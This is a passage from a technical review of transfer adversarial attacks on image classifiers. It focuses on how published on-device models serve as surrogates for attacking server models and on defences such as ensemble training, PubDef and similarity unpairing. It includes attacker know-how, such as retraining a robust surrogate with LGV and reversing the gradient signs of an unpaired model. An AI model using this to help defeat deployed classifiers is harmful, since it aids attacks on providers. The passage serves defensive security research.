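Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used ResNet50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training as surrogates on ImageNet. The training budgets, measured in Euclidean length, ranged from 0.01 to 5, with 0 for standard training. The attacks were targeted, so they had to make the target model output a particular wrong class, which is much harder than causing any error. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a wrong class at random and ran 300 attack steps within 16/255.

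The table gives the percentage of examples that produced the chosen class on five of the targets, all of which had standard training. The first three are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and the last two are transformers.

| Target | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
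| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Against convolutional targets, a budget of about 0.1 worked best and further training reduced success. Attacks on transformers needed a more robust surrogate. Springer and colleagues report that slight robustness in the surrogate also helped untargeted attacks. Against adversarially trained targets, success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust, with no peak at a low budget. Examples from standard surrogates almost never transferred to these targets, even though the attack's 16/255 perturbations were larger than those the targets had learned to resist.

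To find out why, they tested whether two networks respond to the same patterns. They altered one image until the surrogate's last internal layer responded as it did to a second, unrelated image, and checked whether another network also responded similarly to the two images. The average cosine similarity between an EfficientNetB4's responses to the two images was 0.085 when the surrogate was standard, 0.237 when it was trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.074 at a budget of 5. They infer that slightly robust networks rely on features that all the standard networks share to some degree, while strongly robust networks do not use many of the fragile features that standard networks use. This fits the account of Zhang and colleagues, in which a little adversarial training smooths the surrogate before gradient similarity falls much.

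At a budget of 5, similarity was below the standard surrogate's level for six of the eight convolutional targets but still above it for all four transformers. A strongly hardened on-device model may therefore be a poor surrogate for a convolutional server but a slightly better one than usual for a transformer. All the surrogates were ResNet50s, so the best training budget for a phone-sized network could differ.

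### Attacks on robust ImageNet models

The most detailed results on robust targets come from *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which tested 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. Nine are pure transfer attacks and four send queries. It defines the success rate as the share of images on which the attack changes the target's output.

The first experiments used a standard surrogate to attack a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one. The strongest transfer attack was LGV ("large geometric vicinity"), which trains the surrogate for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, saves many versions of it and crafts adversarial examples on them. LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images against the standard target. Against the robust target, it succeeded on 1.3% or 2.9%, as the paper's tables differ. The paper highlights a fall in success rate from 87.39% to 2.17%,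 but this compares a standard ResNet50 with a robust ResNet18, so the change of architecture may account for some of the difference.

No attack succeeded on more than 17% of images against the robust ResNet50. The most successful was Square Attack, which uses no surrogate and sends up to 1,000 queries per image. An attacker who can send many queries may therefore be a greater threat to a robust server than one who has a standard surrogate.

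The robust ResNet50 was still much harder to attack than the standard one at larger budgets. At 16/255, LGV succeeded on 99.7% of images against the standard model and 15.2% against the robust one. Using five times as many attack steps raised the success rate against the robust model only to 16.4%. TREMBA, an attack that combines surrogates with queries, reached 32.7%.

A white-box attack with AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images against the robust ResNet50 at 4/255, so LGV's success rate was between 3% and 7% of the white-box rate. This ratio is similar to the RFR as a measure, but it uses success rates and a stronger white-box attack than PGD-10. Its value is close to the lowest RFRs for robust CIFAR-10 networks (0.03 to 0.05).

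Djilani and colleagues then used a larger surrogate, a WideResNet-101-2, in standard and robust versions. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of four transfer attacks, with the standard surrogate's figure first and the robust surrogate's second. Swin-L is a large transformer and one of the most robust ImageNet models available to them.

| Attack | Standard ResNet50 | Robust ResNet18 | Robust Swin-L |
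|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 / 16.0 | 1.0 / 12.4 | 0.5 / 8.9 |
| Admix | 64.8 / 15.2 | 1.9 / 14.4 | 0.9 / 8.2 |
| GHOST | 49.4 / 18.0 | 1.1 / 14.2 | 0.5 / 8.2 |
| LGV | 87.4 / 81.3 | 2.2 / 2.8 | 1.1 / 1.6 |

Across all the attacks that use a surrogate, replacing a standard surrogate with a robust one lowered average success against the standard target by 35 points and raised it against robust targets by about 6. The gain against robust targets is small in absolute terms, but success against Swin-L often rose more than tenfold. On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were better aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures were very different.

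The newer defences reduce the success of attacks from a robust surrogate less than they reduce white-box success. AutoAttack's white-box success rate fell by about half, from 50.5% of images against the robust ResNet18 to 26.0% against Swin-L. With a robust surrogate, the success rates of the first three attacks in the table fell by only 28% to 43%. Attacks from an unrelated robust surrogate succeed about a quarter as often as a white-box attack on the ResNet18, and about a third as often on Swin-L.

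One of the targets was an ensemble that blends a robust model with a standard one to recover clean accuracy. It resisted AutoAttack slightly better than Swin-L did, but adversarial examples from standard surrogates fooled it more often. With MI-FGSM, they succeeded 2.0% of the time against the ensemble and 0.5% of the time against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's standard model is the weak point. Both rates are low, so a provider that finds adversarial training reduces clean accuracy too much might accept the higher one.

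### Retraining can remove a surrogate's robustness

Unlike the other transfer attacks, LGV still fooled the standard ResNet50 on 81% of images when it used the robust surrogate, and it gained almost nothing against robust targets. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of the networks that LGV had collected from the robust surrogate, and all ten had 0% robust accuracy. Ten variants that GHOST had made from the same surrogate, without retraining it, averaged 51.5%. LGV's short retraining had in effect turned the robust surrogate back into a standard one.

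This is a problem for a provider that keeps a standard server and hardens only the published model. The direct experiment tested such on-device models only with attacks that do not retrain the surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* shows that retraining could make a large difference. With a defended surrogate of middling robustness, LGV, which retrains the surrogate, raised the average error of standard CIFAR-10 targets to 92%, while none of the other eight attacks raised it above 30%. With a standard surrogate, LGV raised it to 98%.

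The attacker needs labelled training data for this retraining, and someone with enough data could train a standard surrogate from scratch. But retraining takes much less computation (five epochs in Djilani and colleagues' set-up) and starts from the provider's own parameters. In the larger study, LGV did not work with some models in an inference-only form. Shipping the on-device model in such a form makes the attack less convenient, although an attacker with the parameters could probably rebuild a trainable version. Nobody appears to have used LGV on a hardened phone model to attack its own provider's server.

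### The choice of surrogate as a game

An attacker who does not know whether the server is robust has to guess which surrogate to use. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* treats this as a game. The researchers used 18 of 181 models as surrogates and attacked the other 163. The targets were 12 standard and 66 defended CIFAR-10 models, attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 68 standard and 17 defended ImageNet models, attacked with perturbations of up to 4/255. The defended models come from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

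The attacker chooses a standard or a defended surrogate, and the provider chooses a standard or a defended target. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate on the attacked images, including errors the target would have made without the attack. The table gives the payoffs, in percent, for the VNI-FGSM attack.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, standard target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, standard target | ImageNet, defended target |
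|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

In the first version of the game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose a defended model on CIFAR-10, and the error rate is 29.47%.

On ImageNet no fixed pair of choices is stable. If both sides use defended models, the provider would do slightly better by switching to a standard one (34.84% instead of 36.41%). The attacker would then switch to a standard surrogate and reach 58.16%, which would send the provider back to a defended model. The equilibrium is therefore a mixture. If the provider deploys a standard model with probability $q$, the attacker has no preference between surrogates when

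$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.215$. The attacker, by the same reasoning, uses a standard surrogate about 5% of the time. The expected error rate is 36.07%.

In the second version, a Stackelberg game, the provider announces its choice first and the attacker responds. On ImageNet the provider does best by announcing a defended model, and the error rate is 36.41%, which is 0.34 points higher than with secret choices. On CIFAR-10 the error rate is the same either way. Across nine attacks and two datasets, announcing first raises the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker can also choose among the attacks, the increase is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

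The researchers conclude that openness about defences can conflict with security. Their figures show this conflict, but its effect is very small compared with the benefit of the defence. An ImageNet model disclosed as defended had 36% error under VNI-FGSM, compared with 58% for one disclosed as standard.

The small difference of 0.34 points arises because the provider in the second game may announce only a fixed choice. In a zero-sum game, a provider could announce that it uses a standard model 21.5% of the time and still hold the attacker to 36.07%, as long as the attacker cannot tell which model will handle a given picture. The difference therefore measures the benefit of mixing models, not of hiding the policy.

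Keeping the server's training secret helps more against an attacker who guesses wrong. Attackers who could pick any of the nine attacks but had only standard surrogates caused 12.6 points less error on defended CIFAR-10 models than attackers with a free choice of surrogate, and 4.2 points less on ImageNet. But an attacker who can upload pictures can find out whether the server is defended. At the CIFAR-10 error rates, ten VNI-FGSM examples from a standard surrogate would produce about nine errors on a standard server and one or two on a defended one. The ImageNet rates are closer together, so the same test would take a few dozen uploads.

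The robustness of a defended surrogate made little difference to its success. The researchers took one CIFAR-10 model from each tenth of the robustness ranking and used each one to attack all the other defended models. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack and was not consistently positive or negative. An attacker therefore does not need a surrogate as robust as the server. If this also applies to phone-sized models, an on-device model could be a useful surrogate for a robust server despite being much less robust.

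### The disagreement about standard targets

*Defense That Attacks* (2025), by contrast, found that robust surrogates produced stronger attacks than standard ones even against standard targets. The researchers adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and took standard versions of the same architectures from a public library. They tested transfer from four small surrogates (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) to eight larger targets, using both versions of each model, and attacked 2,000 images at 16/255. Robust targets had 13.16% accuracy on examples from robust surrogates and 48.09% on examples from standard ones. Standard targets had 26.58% and 32.88%, respectively.

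The researchers emphasise that robust surrogates did best against robust targets. That ordering partly reflects the targets' clean accuracy, which averaged 64% for the robust targets and 78% for the standard ones. Robust surrogates lowered accuracy by about 51 points on the robust targets and 52 on the standard ones, but the robust targets still lost a larger share of their clean accuracy.

The next table compares the studies by how many points of accuracy the attack removes. The first two columns are averages over the nine attacks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, and the defended surrogate is the one with middling robustness. The last column comes from *Defense That Attacks*.

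| Surrogate and target | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard against standard | 71 | 33 | 45 |
| Robust against standard | 21 | 8 | 52 |
| Standard against robust | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Robust against robust | 9 | 4 | 51 |

In all three columns, robust surrogates outperform standard ones against robust targets. Against standard targets, robust surrogates do much worse at the smaller budgets and slightly better at 16/255. Djilani and colleagues, who also worked at 4/255, found the same pattern as in the first two columns.

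The attack budget is the best-supported explanation. When Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial services, raising only the budget, from 8/255 to 16/255, brought their strongly trained surrogate level with the standard one or ahead of it. This fits their finding that smoothness matters more, and gradient similarity less, as the budget grows. The results of Springer and colleagues, also at 16/255, support this explanation too. Their surrogate with a training budget of 1 beat the standard one on eight of the ten targets in their main comparison.

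The training budget probably contributes. *Defense That Attacks* used a budget of 2/255, so the attacks were eight times larger than the perturbations the robust models had trained on. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, the robust DenseNet121 kept 13% accuracy, whereas the robust surrogate of Djilani and colleagues kept about half under AutoAttack even after GHOST had perturbed it. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* may therefore be "slightly robust" in the sense of Springer and colleagues, but it is hard to say how robust they are. A change of 2/255 to every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image has a Euclidean length of about 3, so this training is at most as demanding as training with a Euclidean budget of about 3, and could be equivalent to a much smaller budget.

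At small attack budgets, light adversarial training alone does not seem to make a surrogate's attacks transfer better than those of a standard surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that even the least robust of the defended ImageNet surrogates lowered the accuracy of standard targets by only 5 points, compared with 33 for the standard surrogates. However, that surrogate came from a public ranking of defences, where even the least robust model may be well above the slightly robust range.

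The four surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* have between 3.5 and 8.1 million parameters, and the WideResNet-101-2 of Djilani and colleagues is many times larger. Neither study varied the size of the surrogate while keeping the training and the attack the same, so the effect of size is an open question. The question matters more here than it would elsewhere because the surrogates relevant to phones are small.

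The attack method also differs. *Defense That Attacks* used only momentum integrated gradients in its transfer tests. At each step, this method averages the gradients over copies of the image at 20 brightness levels between black and full brightness. Averaging should smooth a standard surrogate's jagged gradient, which would help standard surrogates more than robust ones. If so, the method would make the robust surrogates' advantage look smaller and could not have caused it, but the study has no comparison to confirm this.

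*Defense That Attacks* does not discuss another difference between its robust and standard models. The researchers trained all the robust models themselves, with one recipe for the convolutional networks and another for the transformers. They took the standard models ready-made from a library, which may have used quite different augmentation and schedules. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation alone can sharply reduce transfer, so some of the apparent weakness of the standard surrogates may come from the library's training recipes.

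The researchers attribute their result to the image features each network uses. They mapped which pixels influence a DenseNet121's prediction for a picture of an ostrich. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, and the standard version on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. Perturbations of shapes that every network uses should transfer more widely than perturbations of textures that matter mainly to one network. This explanation is plausible and close to that of Springer and colleagues, but it implies that robust surrogates should also have an advantage at 4/255, where the other two studies found a large disadvantage.

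A direct test would be to attack the same targets with the same surrogates at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. *Defense That Attacks* reports that its models and code have been released, so this would not require any training. Djilani and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255 for standard surrogates only.

A provider that adversarially trains only its on-device model should not assume that this makes a standard server harder to attack. Of the surrogates compared, MobileNetV2 is the most like a phone model, and adversarial training strengthened its attacks the most. Averaged over the per-model results in *Defense That Attacks*, the accuracy of standard targets was 40% against examples from the standard MobileNetV2 and 28% against examples from the adversarially trained one. The provider would do better to train with a large perturbation budget than a small one, and to test the server with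 perturbations at least as large as an attacker would accept.

### What a published copy tells the attacker

A quantised or pruned copy of a robust server model usually gives the attacker a robust surrogate for a robust target. The attacker can confirm that the copy is robust by running PGD on it offline and measuring how often the attack fails. This in effect reveals the provider's choice of a robust model, so the version of the game in which that choice is secret no longer applies.

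The announcement by itself lowers accuracy by at most about one point in the game's results. The on-device copy helps the attacker more. Anyone can download a robust surrogate for ImageNet or CIFAR-10 from RobustBench, but no such public collection exists for a company's private filter categories, so an attacker without the copy would have to train a robust surrogate.

A near-copy of the target is a much better surrogate than the robust models in these comparisons, none of which was derived from its target. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, attacks built on unrelated robust surrogates did roughly a quarter to a third as much damage as AutoAttack, whereas attacks built on the quantised copy in the direct experiment did as much damage as a white-box attack. The large studies are therefore better evidence about compact on-device models trained from scratch than about derived ones, and their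 figures for robust surrogates probably understate the damage a near-copy would do.

*Defense That Attacks* includes a few pairs of models from the same architecture family, which are the closest these comparisons come to derived models. The table gives the larger model's accuracy, in percent, on adversarial examples generated on the smaller one.

| Pair | Standard target: standard / robust surrogate | Robust target: standard / robust surrogate |
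|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 | 8.5 / 12.0 | 46.6 / 6.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4 / 22.9 | 43.1 / 6.4 |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 33.9 / 39.5 | 48.3 / 6.9 |

Against standard targets, attacks transfer better from the standard surrogate than from the robust one in all three families, even at 16/255, the opposite of the study's average result. A provider with a standard server model and an on-device model from the same family might therefore gain some protection by adversarially training the on-device model, at least against attackers who do not retrain it.

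Sharing an architecture family with a robust target makes a standard surrogate little better. The standard DenseNet121 left the robust DenseNet201 with 46.6% accuracy, and the other three standard surrogates left it with 43.5% to 48.7%. A provider with a robust server could therefore publish a smaller standard model from the same family without giving attackers a noticeably better surrogate than an unrelated standard model. The models in these pairs share a design but no parameters, so the result does not extend to pruned copies or extracted sub-networks.

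A student distilled from a robust server could act as a robust or a standard surrogate, and the provider can find out which by attacking the student directly before release. If the student resists these attacks, attackers will have a robust surrogate for the robust server, and the provider should expect more transfer than the RFR of 0.05 in the direct experiment.

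## Training aimed at the published model

Ordinary adversarial training trains a server model on examples crafted on that same model. A provider about to publish an on-device model already has the exact surrogate that many attackers will use. It can train the server model on examples crafted on that surrogate, or alter the surrogate before release so that its gradients no longer match the server model's.

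### Ensemble adversarial training

Training on other models' adversarial examples began as a fix for single-step adversarial training, which developers had used on ImageNet instead of PGD training to save computation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network trained this way can resist single-step attacks without becoming robust. It learns a loss that curves so sharply around each image that a single step goes in a poor direction. One such network, an Inception v3, misclassified 26.6% of images under a single-step white-box attack at 16/256, not far above its clean error of 22.0%. The worst attack transferred from other networks raised its error to 40.8%, and a white-box attack that took a small random step before using the gradient raised it to 64.8%.

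In ensemble adversarial training, the developer replaces half the images in each batch with adversarial examples crafted either on the network being trained or on one of a few pretrained networks. The pretrained networks stay fixed, so training cannot weaken the attacks crafted on them and can only teach the new network to classify those examples correctly.

When two already trained networks supplied adversarial examples for training, Inception v3's error under the worst transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while its clean error rose by 1.6 points. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, error under transfer fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, and clean error rose by 0.4 points. The test attacks came from networks not used in training. Adding a third source network reduced Inception v3's error under transfer by only another 0.6 points and raised its error under the single-step white-box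 attack from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues therefore attribute most of the benefit to generating attacks separately from the network being trained, and little to the variety of sources.

A provider that already trains with PGD has less to gain from the separation, because misleading gradients are less likely to defeat a multi-step attack. The ensemble-trained networks stayed vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks, so a quantised copy of one would still be an effective surrogate. Transfer attacks have also improved since 2017. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a gain of about 10% in attack success on four adversarially trained Inception networks, three of them ensemble-trained, using transformer surrogates.

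### Training against known public models

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) used no attacks on the model being trained. They assume an attacker who can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a network or send the target many queries. They reason that rate limits and monitoring can stop query attacks, but nothing stops someone from attacking a downloaded model on their own computer.

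This makes the attacker's options finite: each one is a pair of a source model and an attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice as a game. In a simple version with four source models and PGD, the provider trains four networks, each against one source, and picks one at random for each input. If both sides play their best mixed strategies, the provider gets 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained against all four sources did much better, with between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy depending on the source. The provider therefore minimises

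$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L_s(x,y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L_s(x_i, y)\Big],$$

where $x_i$ is the image altered by attack $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight on that attack. In practice, drawing one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as anything more elaborate.

This training flattens the server's loss along a few known directions for each image, whereas ordinary adversarial training must flatten it along all directions. The narrower training should therefore reduce clean accuracy less but give no protection against white-box attacks, and Sitawarin and colleagues found both effects.

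They grouped the source models by how other developers had trained them, which was with ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-pixel budget, adversarial training with a Euclidean budget, or training for resistance to noise and blur. They took one model from each group and replaced it if another in the group proved more dangerous. They used only three groups for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because they could find few models trained with a Euclidean budget. They then tested the result on all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under the single worst combination, in percent.

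| Server model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Best ordinary adversarial training, same architecture | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| Trained against public models | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

Nearly all the test attacks used a source model or an algorithm not used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% on the attacks used in training and 88.6% on the strongest of the others. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the figures were 70.6% and 63.0%.

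The small loss of clean accuracy weakens Hong and colleagues' objection to changing the server's training. A provider might well accept a loss of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, or even 1.8 points on ImageNet.

### Using the provider's own on-device model as the source

The method does not apply directly to a derived model. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that it suits only models whose parameters stay secret, and their networks have 0% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack. If the provider trained a server model this way and then quantised it for phones, an attacker could use the copy to find every direction in which the server model's loss is still steep. Attacks made on that copy would probably transfer nearly every time, as they do with a standard server model.

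The provider therefore has to choose the on-device model before it trains the server model. This is simple for a compact model trained from scratch. If the on-device model is quantised or pruned, the provider could publish a quantised or pruned copy of its current server model, then train a replacement server model from new initial parameters on adversarial examples crafted on that copy. It would never publish anything derived from the replacement. The on-device model would still be accurate and easy to make, but each new release would require another round of server training.

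Training against the published model alone would also leave the server model vulnerable to some attacks built on other models. When Sitawarin and colleagues left out the source model trained with a Euclidean budget, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the worst attack fell from 88.6% to 60.1%. Leaving out the source trained for noise and blur lowered it to 56.9%. Networks trained against a single source did far worse than those trained against all four. A provider with private filter categories has no public models to use as sources, so it would have to train some extra ones itself, including a robust one.

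No published experiment appears to have trained an image classifier against its provider's own on-device model. The closest is the file-type experiment of Nasr and colleagues, in which the private model resisted examples crafted on the public one only while the number of changed bytes stayed near the training budget. Two papers from 2026 cover neighbouring questions:

- *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) casts doubt on how widely protection against one attack carries over. After training on PGD examples, five deepfake detectors were fooled by PGD less than 1% of the time, but FGSM fooled them 7% to 43% of the time. Mixing examples from many surrogates and attacks helped in general but seems to have harmed the training of some detectors.
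- *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) is more encouraging for a provider whose two models must share some components. It varied one part of a system, such as the image encoder, and kept the rest the same. Transfer was strong only when the varied parts had similar robust behaviour, so the shared parts did not make it inevitable.

### Similarity unpairing

The provider can instead leave the server alone and change the on-device model. Hong and colleagues compared several measures of similarity between the two models and found that the cosine between their input gradients predicted transfer best. Similarity unpairing fine-tunes a model to keep its accuracy while lowering that cosine:

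$$\min_{\theta_o}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L_o(x,y) + \lambda \cos\big(\nabla_x L_s(x,y),\, \nabla_x L_o(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The server's parameters stay fixed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a full-size copy of their CIFAR-10 ResNet50 for 20 epochs, a tenth of the server's training. With $\lambda = 1$, the RFR under PGD-10 fell from 1.00 to 0.09 and accuracy was 91%, one point below a copy fine-tuned without the penalty. P-RGF succeeded on 15% of images with this model as its surrogate and 28% with no surrogate, so an attacker would do better without the published model.

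The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the RFR was still 1.00, and at $\lambda = 10$ it was 0.86 and accuracy fell to 72%. Penalising similar outputs instead of similar gradients reduced the RFR only to about 0.6, and penalising similar internal activations had no effect.

A full-size copy is too large for a phone, so the provider also has to compress the model. Hong and colleagues tried unpairing before, after and during compression. The table gives the on-device model's clean accuracy (%), RFR under PGD-10 and P-RGF fooling rate (%).

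| On-device model | No unpairing | Unpaired before | Unpaired after | Unpaired during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, quantised | 91 / 1.00 / 100 | 68 / 0.58 / 80 | 91 / 0.31 / 74 | accuracy 47 |
| CIFAR-10, pruned | 88 / 1.00 / 100 | 89 / 0.55 / 83 | 91 / 0.46 / 81 | accuracy about 20 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled ResNet18 | 88 / 0.70 / 85 | 90 / 0.73 / 94 | 84 / 0.37 / 43 | 89 / 0.85 / 94 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled NASNet | 82 / 0.40 / 62 | 87 / 0.52 / 79 | 88 / 0.41 / 78 | 89 / 0.69 / 86 |
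| ImageNet, quantised | 76 / 1.00 / 100 | 75 / 0.93 / 99 | 73 / 0.91 / 97 | – |
| ImageNet, pruned | 73 / 1.00 / 100 | 73 / 0.94 / 99 | 74 / 0.99 / 98 | – |

Unpairing after compression usually works best. Unpairing during quantisation failed because it requires the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of one network to have very different gradients, although their parameters are almost the same. In Hong and colleagues' figures, unpairing during distillation raised the RFR and fooling rate for both students, although they write that it also reduces vulnerability. For the NASNet student, no order of steps helped. Its accuracy rose by five to seven points, and it became a better surrogate for P-RGF.

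Unpairing works poorly on ImageNet. An unpaired quantised copy had an RFR of 0.91, so it is still a better surrogate than a ResNet50 that the attacker trains independently, which had an RFR of 0.74. Publishing the unpaired copy therefore makes the server easier to attack than publishing nothing. Unpairing raised the average number of queries in a P-RGF attack from 13 to 240, but this helps only if the provider notices a few hundred queries. A sub-network extracted from a once-for-all ImageNet model gave much the same result, with an RFR of 0.98 and an average of 220 queries. Hong and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate or longer fine-tuning might do better.

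The gap probably arises because the penalty applies to the gradient at the original image, while PGD recomputes the gradient after every step. On ImageNet, unpairing lowered the quantised copy's RFR to 0.43 under the single-step FGSM, but the second and later steps of PGD apparently recovered most of the lost alignment. Hong and colleagues did not try PGD with more than ten steps or from random starting points, which might raise the CIFAR-10 figures too.

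### Comparison with adversarial training

Hong and colleagues state that unpairing reduces vulnerability more than any adversarially trained on-device model does, without loss of accuracy. They base this on the uncompressed ResNet50. The next table compares adversarial training with unpairing for each architecture, with a standard ResNet50 on the server and the same three figures as before. The unpaired ResNet18 and NASNet are distilled students, and the unpaired ResNet50 was trained with a penalty on similar outputs as well as similar gradients.

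| On-device model | Adversarially trained | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, full size | 83 / 0.27 / 47 | 93 / 0.08 / 34 |
| ResNet18 | 78 / 0.30 / 47 | 84 / 0.37 / 43 |
| NASNet | 75 / 0.42 / 59 | 88 / 0.41 / 78 |
| MobileNetV2 | 82 / 0.22 / 44 | 92 / 0.35 / 75 |
| SqueezeNet | 81 / 0.25 / 47 | 87 / 0.43 / 73 |

Among models small enough for a phone, adversarial training protects against transfer as well as unpairing or better, and it protects much better against P-RGF in three cases out of four. Unpairing keeps 6 to 13 points more clean accuracy. The standard server would keep about 60% accuracy under a PGD-10 transfer attack from the unpaired MobileNetV2, compared with 72% from the adversarially trained MobileNetV2. Unpairing also takes less compute. It adds 10 to 40 epochs of fine-tuning, although each step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the provider has to differentiate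 through an input gradient.

Unpairing, like adversarial training of the on-device model, does not protect against an attacker who trains a surrogate independently. When Nasr and colleagues tried unpairing on Magika, ten epochs of fine-tuning reduced transfer from the public model and hardly affected its accuracy, but they expect a well-resourced attacker to get around the defence by training additional models.

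Training the server against known surrogates could help here. Sitawarin and colleagues list privately trained surrogates as a limitation of their method, but they did not train the server against most of their 24 test models, and an attacker's own network would often resemble those models. On CIFAR-10, the server kept at least 88.6% accuracy against attacks from all of the test models, compared with 68.8% for ordinary adversarial training. A surrogate trained on the defended server's own outputs might be more dangerous, because it could learn that server's particular weaknesses, but Sitawarin and colleagues did not test one.

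The method defends poorly against query attacks. After 1,000 queries of Square Attack, the CIFAR-10 server trained against public models had 8.8% accuracy, while the adversarially trained one had 67.3%. Adding random noise to every input raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, but it lowered the first server's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. A provider that uses this method therefore relies more on noise or query limits than one with a robust server.

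Training aimed at the published model takes less compute than ordinary adversarial training, because the provider crafts the attacks once and reuses them. Sitawarin and colleagues calculate that a 50-epoch run with four sources takes as much compute as 26 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. With the published model as the only source, their formula gives 14 epochs.

The two approaches also differ in what they can do about models already on people's phones. Hong and colleagues advise treating a server model as insecure once the provider has published an ordinary compressed version of it, since attackers can keep that version even if the provider unpairs later releases. The provider could still train a replacement server model against the old release.

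### Attackers who alter the published model

In every test of unpairing so far, the attacker uses the on-device model as published. An attacker who knows about the defence could change the model first. The obvious method is to fine-tune it on ordinary labelled images, because this trains it without the penalty that made the two models' gradients less similar. There appears to be no published test of this, either for similarity unpairing or for a server trained against its published model.

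Some of Hong and colleagues' results suggest that altering an unpaired model can make it a better surrogate. When they unpaired a full-size ResNet50 and then pruned 30% of its connections, the RFR was 0.55, compared with 0.09 without pruning. Quantising an unpaired ResNet50 gave 0.58. The fine-tuning settings may have differed between these experiments, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but an attacker can prune or quantise a downloaded model as easily as the provider can.

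Distillation gives a stronger hint that an attacker could undo unpairing. A student of an unpaired teacher had an RFR of 0.73, about the same as a student of the unmodified server (0.70), although Hong and colleagues had expected it to inherit the teacher's dissimilarity from the server. An attacker could distill the published model in the same way, by training a new network on its outputs. This would gain the attacker little on CIFAR-10, where a surrogate trained from scratch reaches 0.66, but it could matter more when the company's training set is private.

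It is harder to judge whether fine-tuning would work as well. Ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet50 for 200 epochs left its RFR against the original at about 1.0 under PGD-10, so a copy that starts out aligned with the server tends to stay aligned. Fine-tuning an unpaired copy might move its gradients back towards the server's or in some other direction. LGV's short retraining removed the robustness of a hardened surrogate and made it effective for attacking standard targets, which suggests that gradient properties added by special training can disappear quickly.

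The penalty allows a simpler attack because its cosine term is lowest at −1, where the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker can then reverse the published model's gradient, which makes that model as useful as an exact copy. Suppose the server's gradient is (3, −2, 1), the published model's gradient has the signs (−, +, −), and the budget is 0.1. The usual attack lowers the server's loss by 0.6, but reversing every sign raises it by 0.6, as much as a white-box attack would. Hong and colleagues do not report whether unpairing produced negative cosines or whether reversed attacks worked. A provider could avoid the problem by penalising the square of the cosine, which is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular.

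## What studies of deployed systems show

The experiments so far assume that an attacker can obtain the on-device model's parameters and that the on-device model resembles the server model. Studies of phone apps largely confirm the first assumption, but the resemblance between the two models varies much more. Of two commercial services tested in 2022, one shipped a copy of the server model and the other a model that barely helped an attacker.

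### Access to models in apps

Most developers leave the models in their apps unprotected. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, searched 62,583 Android apps and found neural networks in 568 of them. Of the 245 distinct models, 177 had no protection, 60 had encryption or similar protection, and eight used a private format. The researchers recovered all the models except the eight in a private format, including the 60 protected ones.

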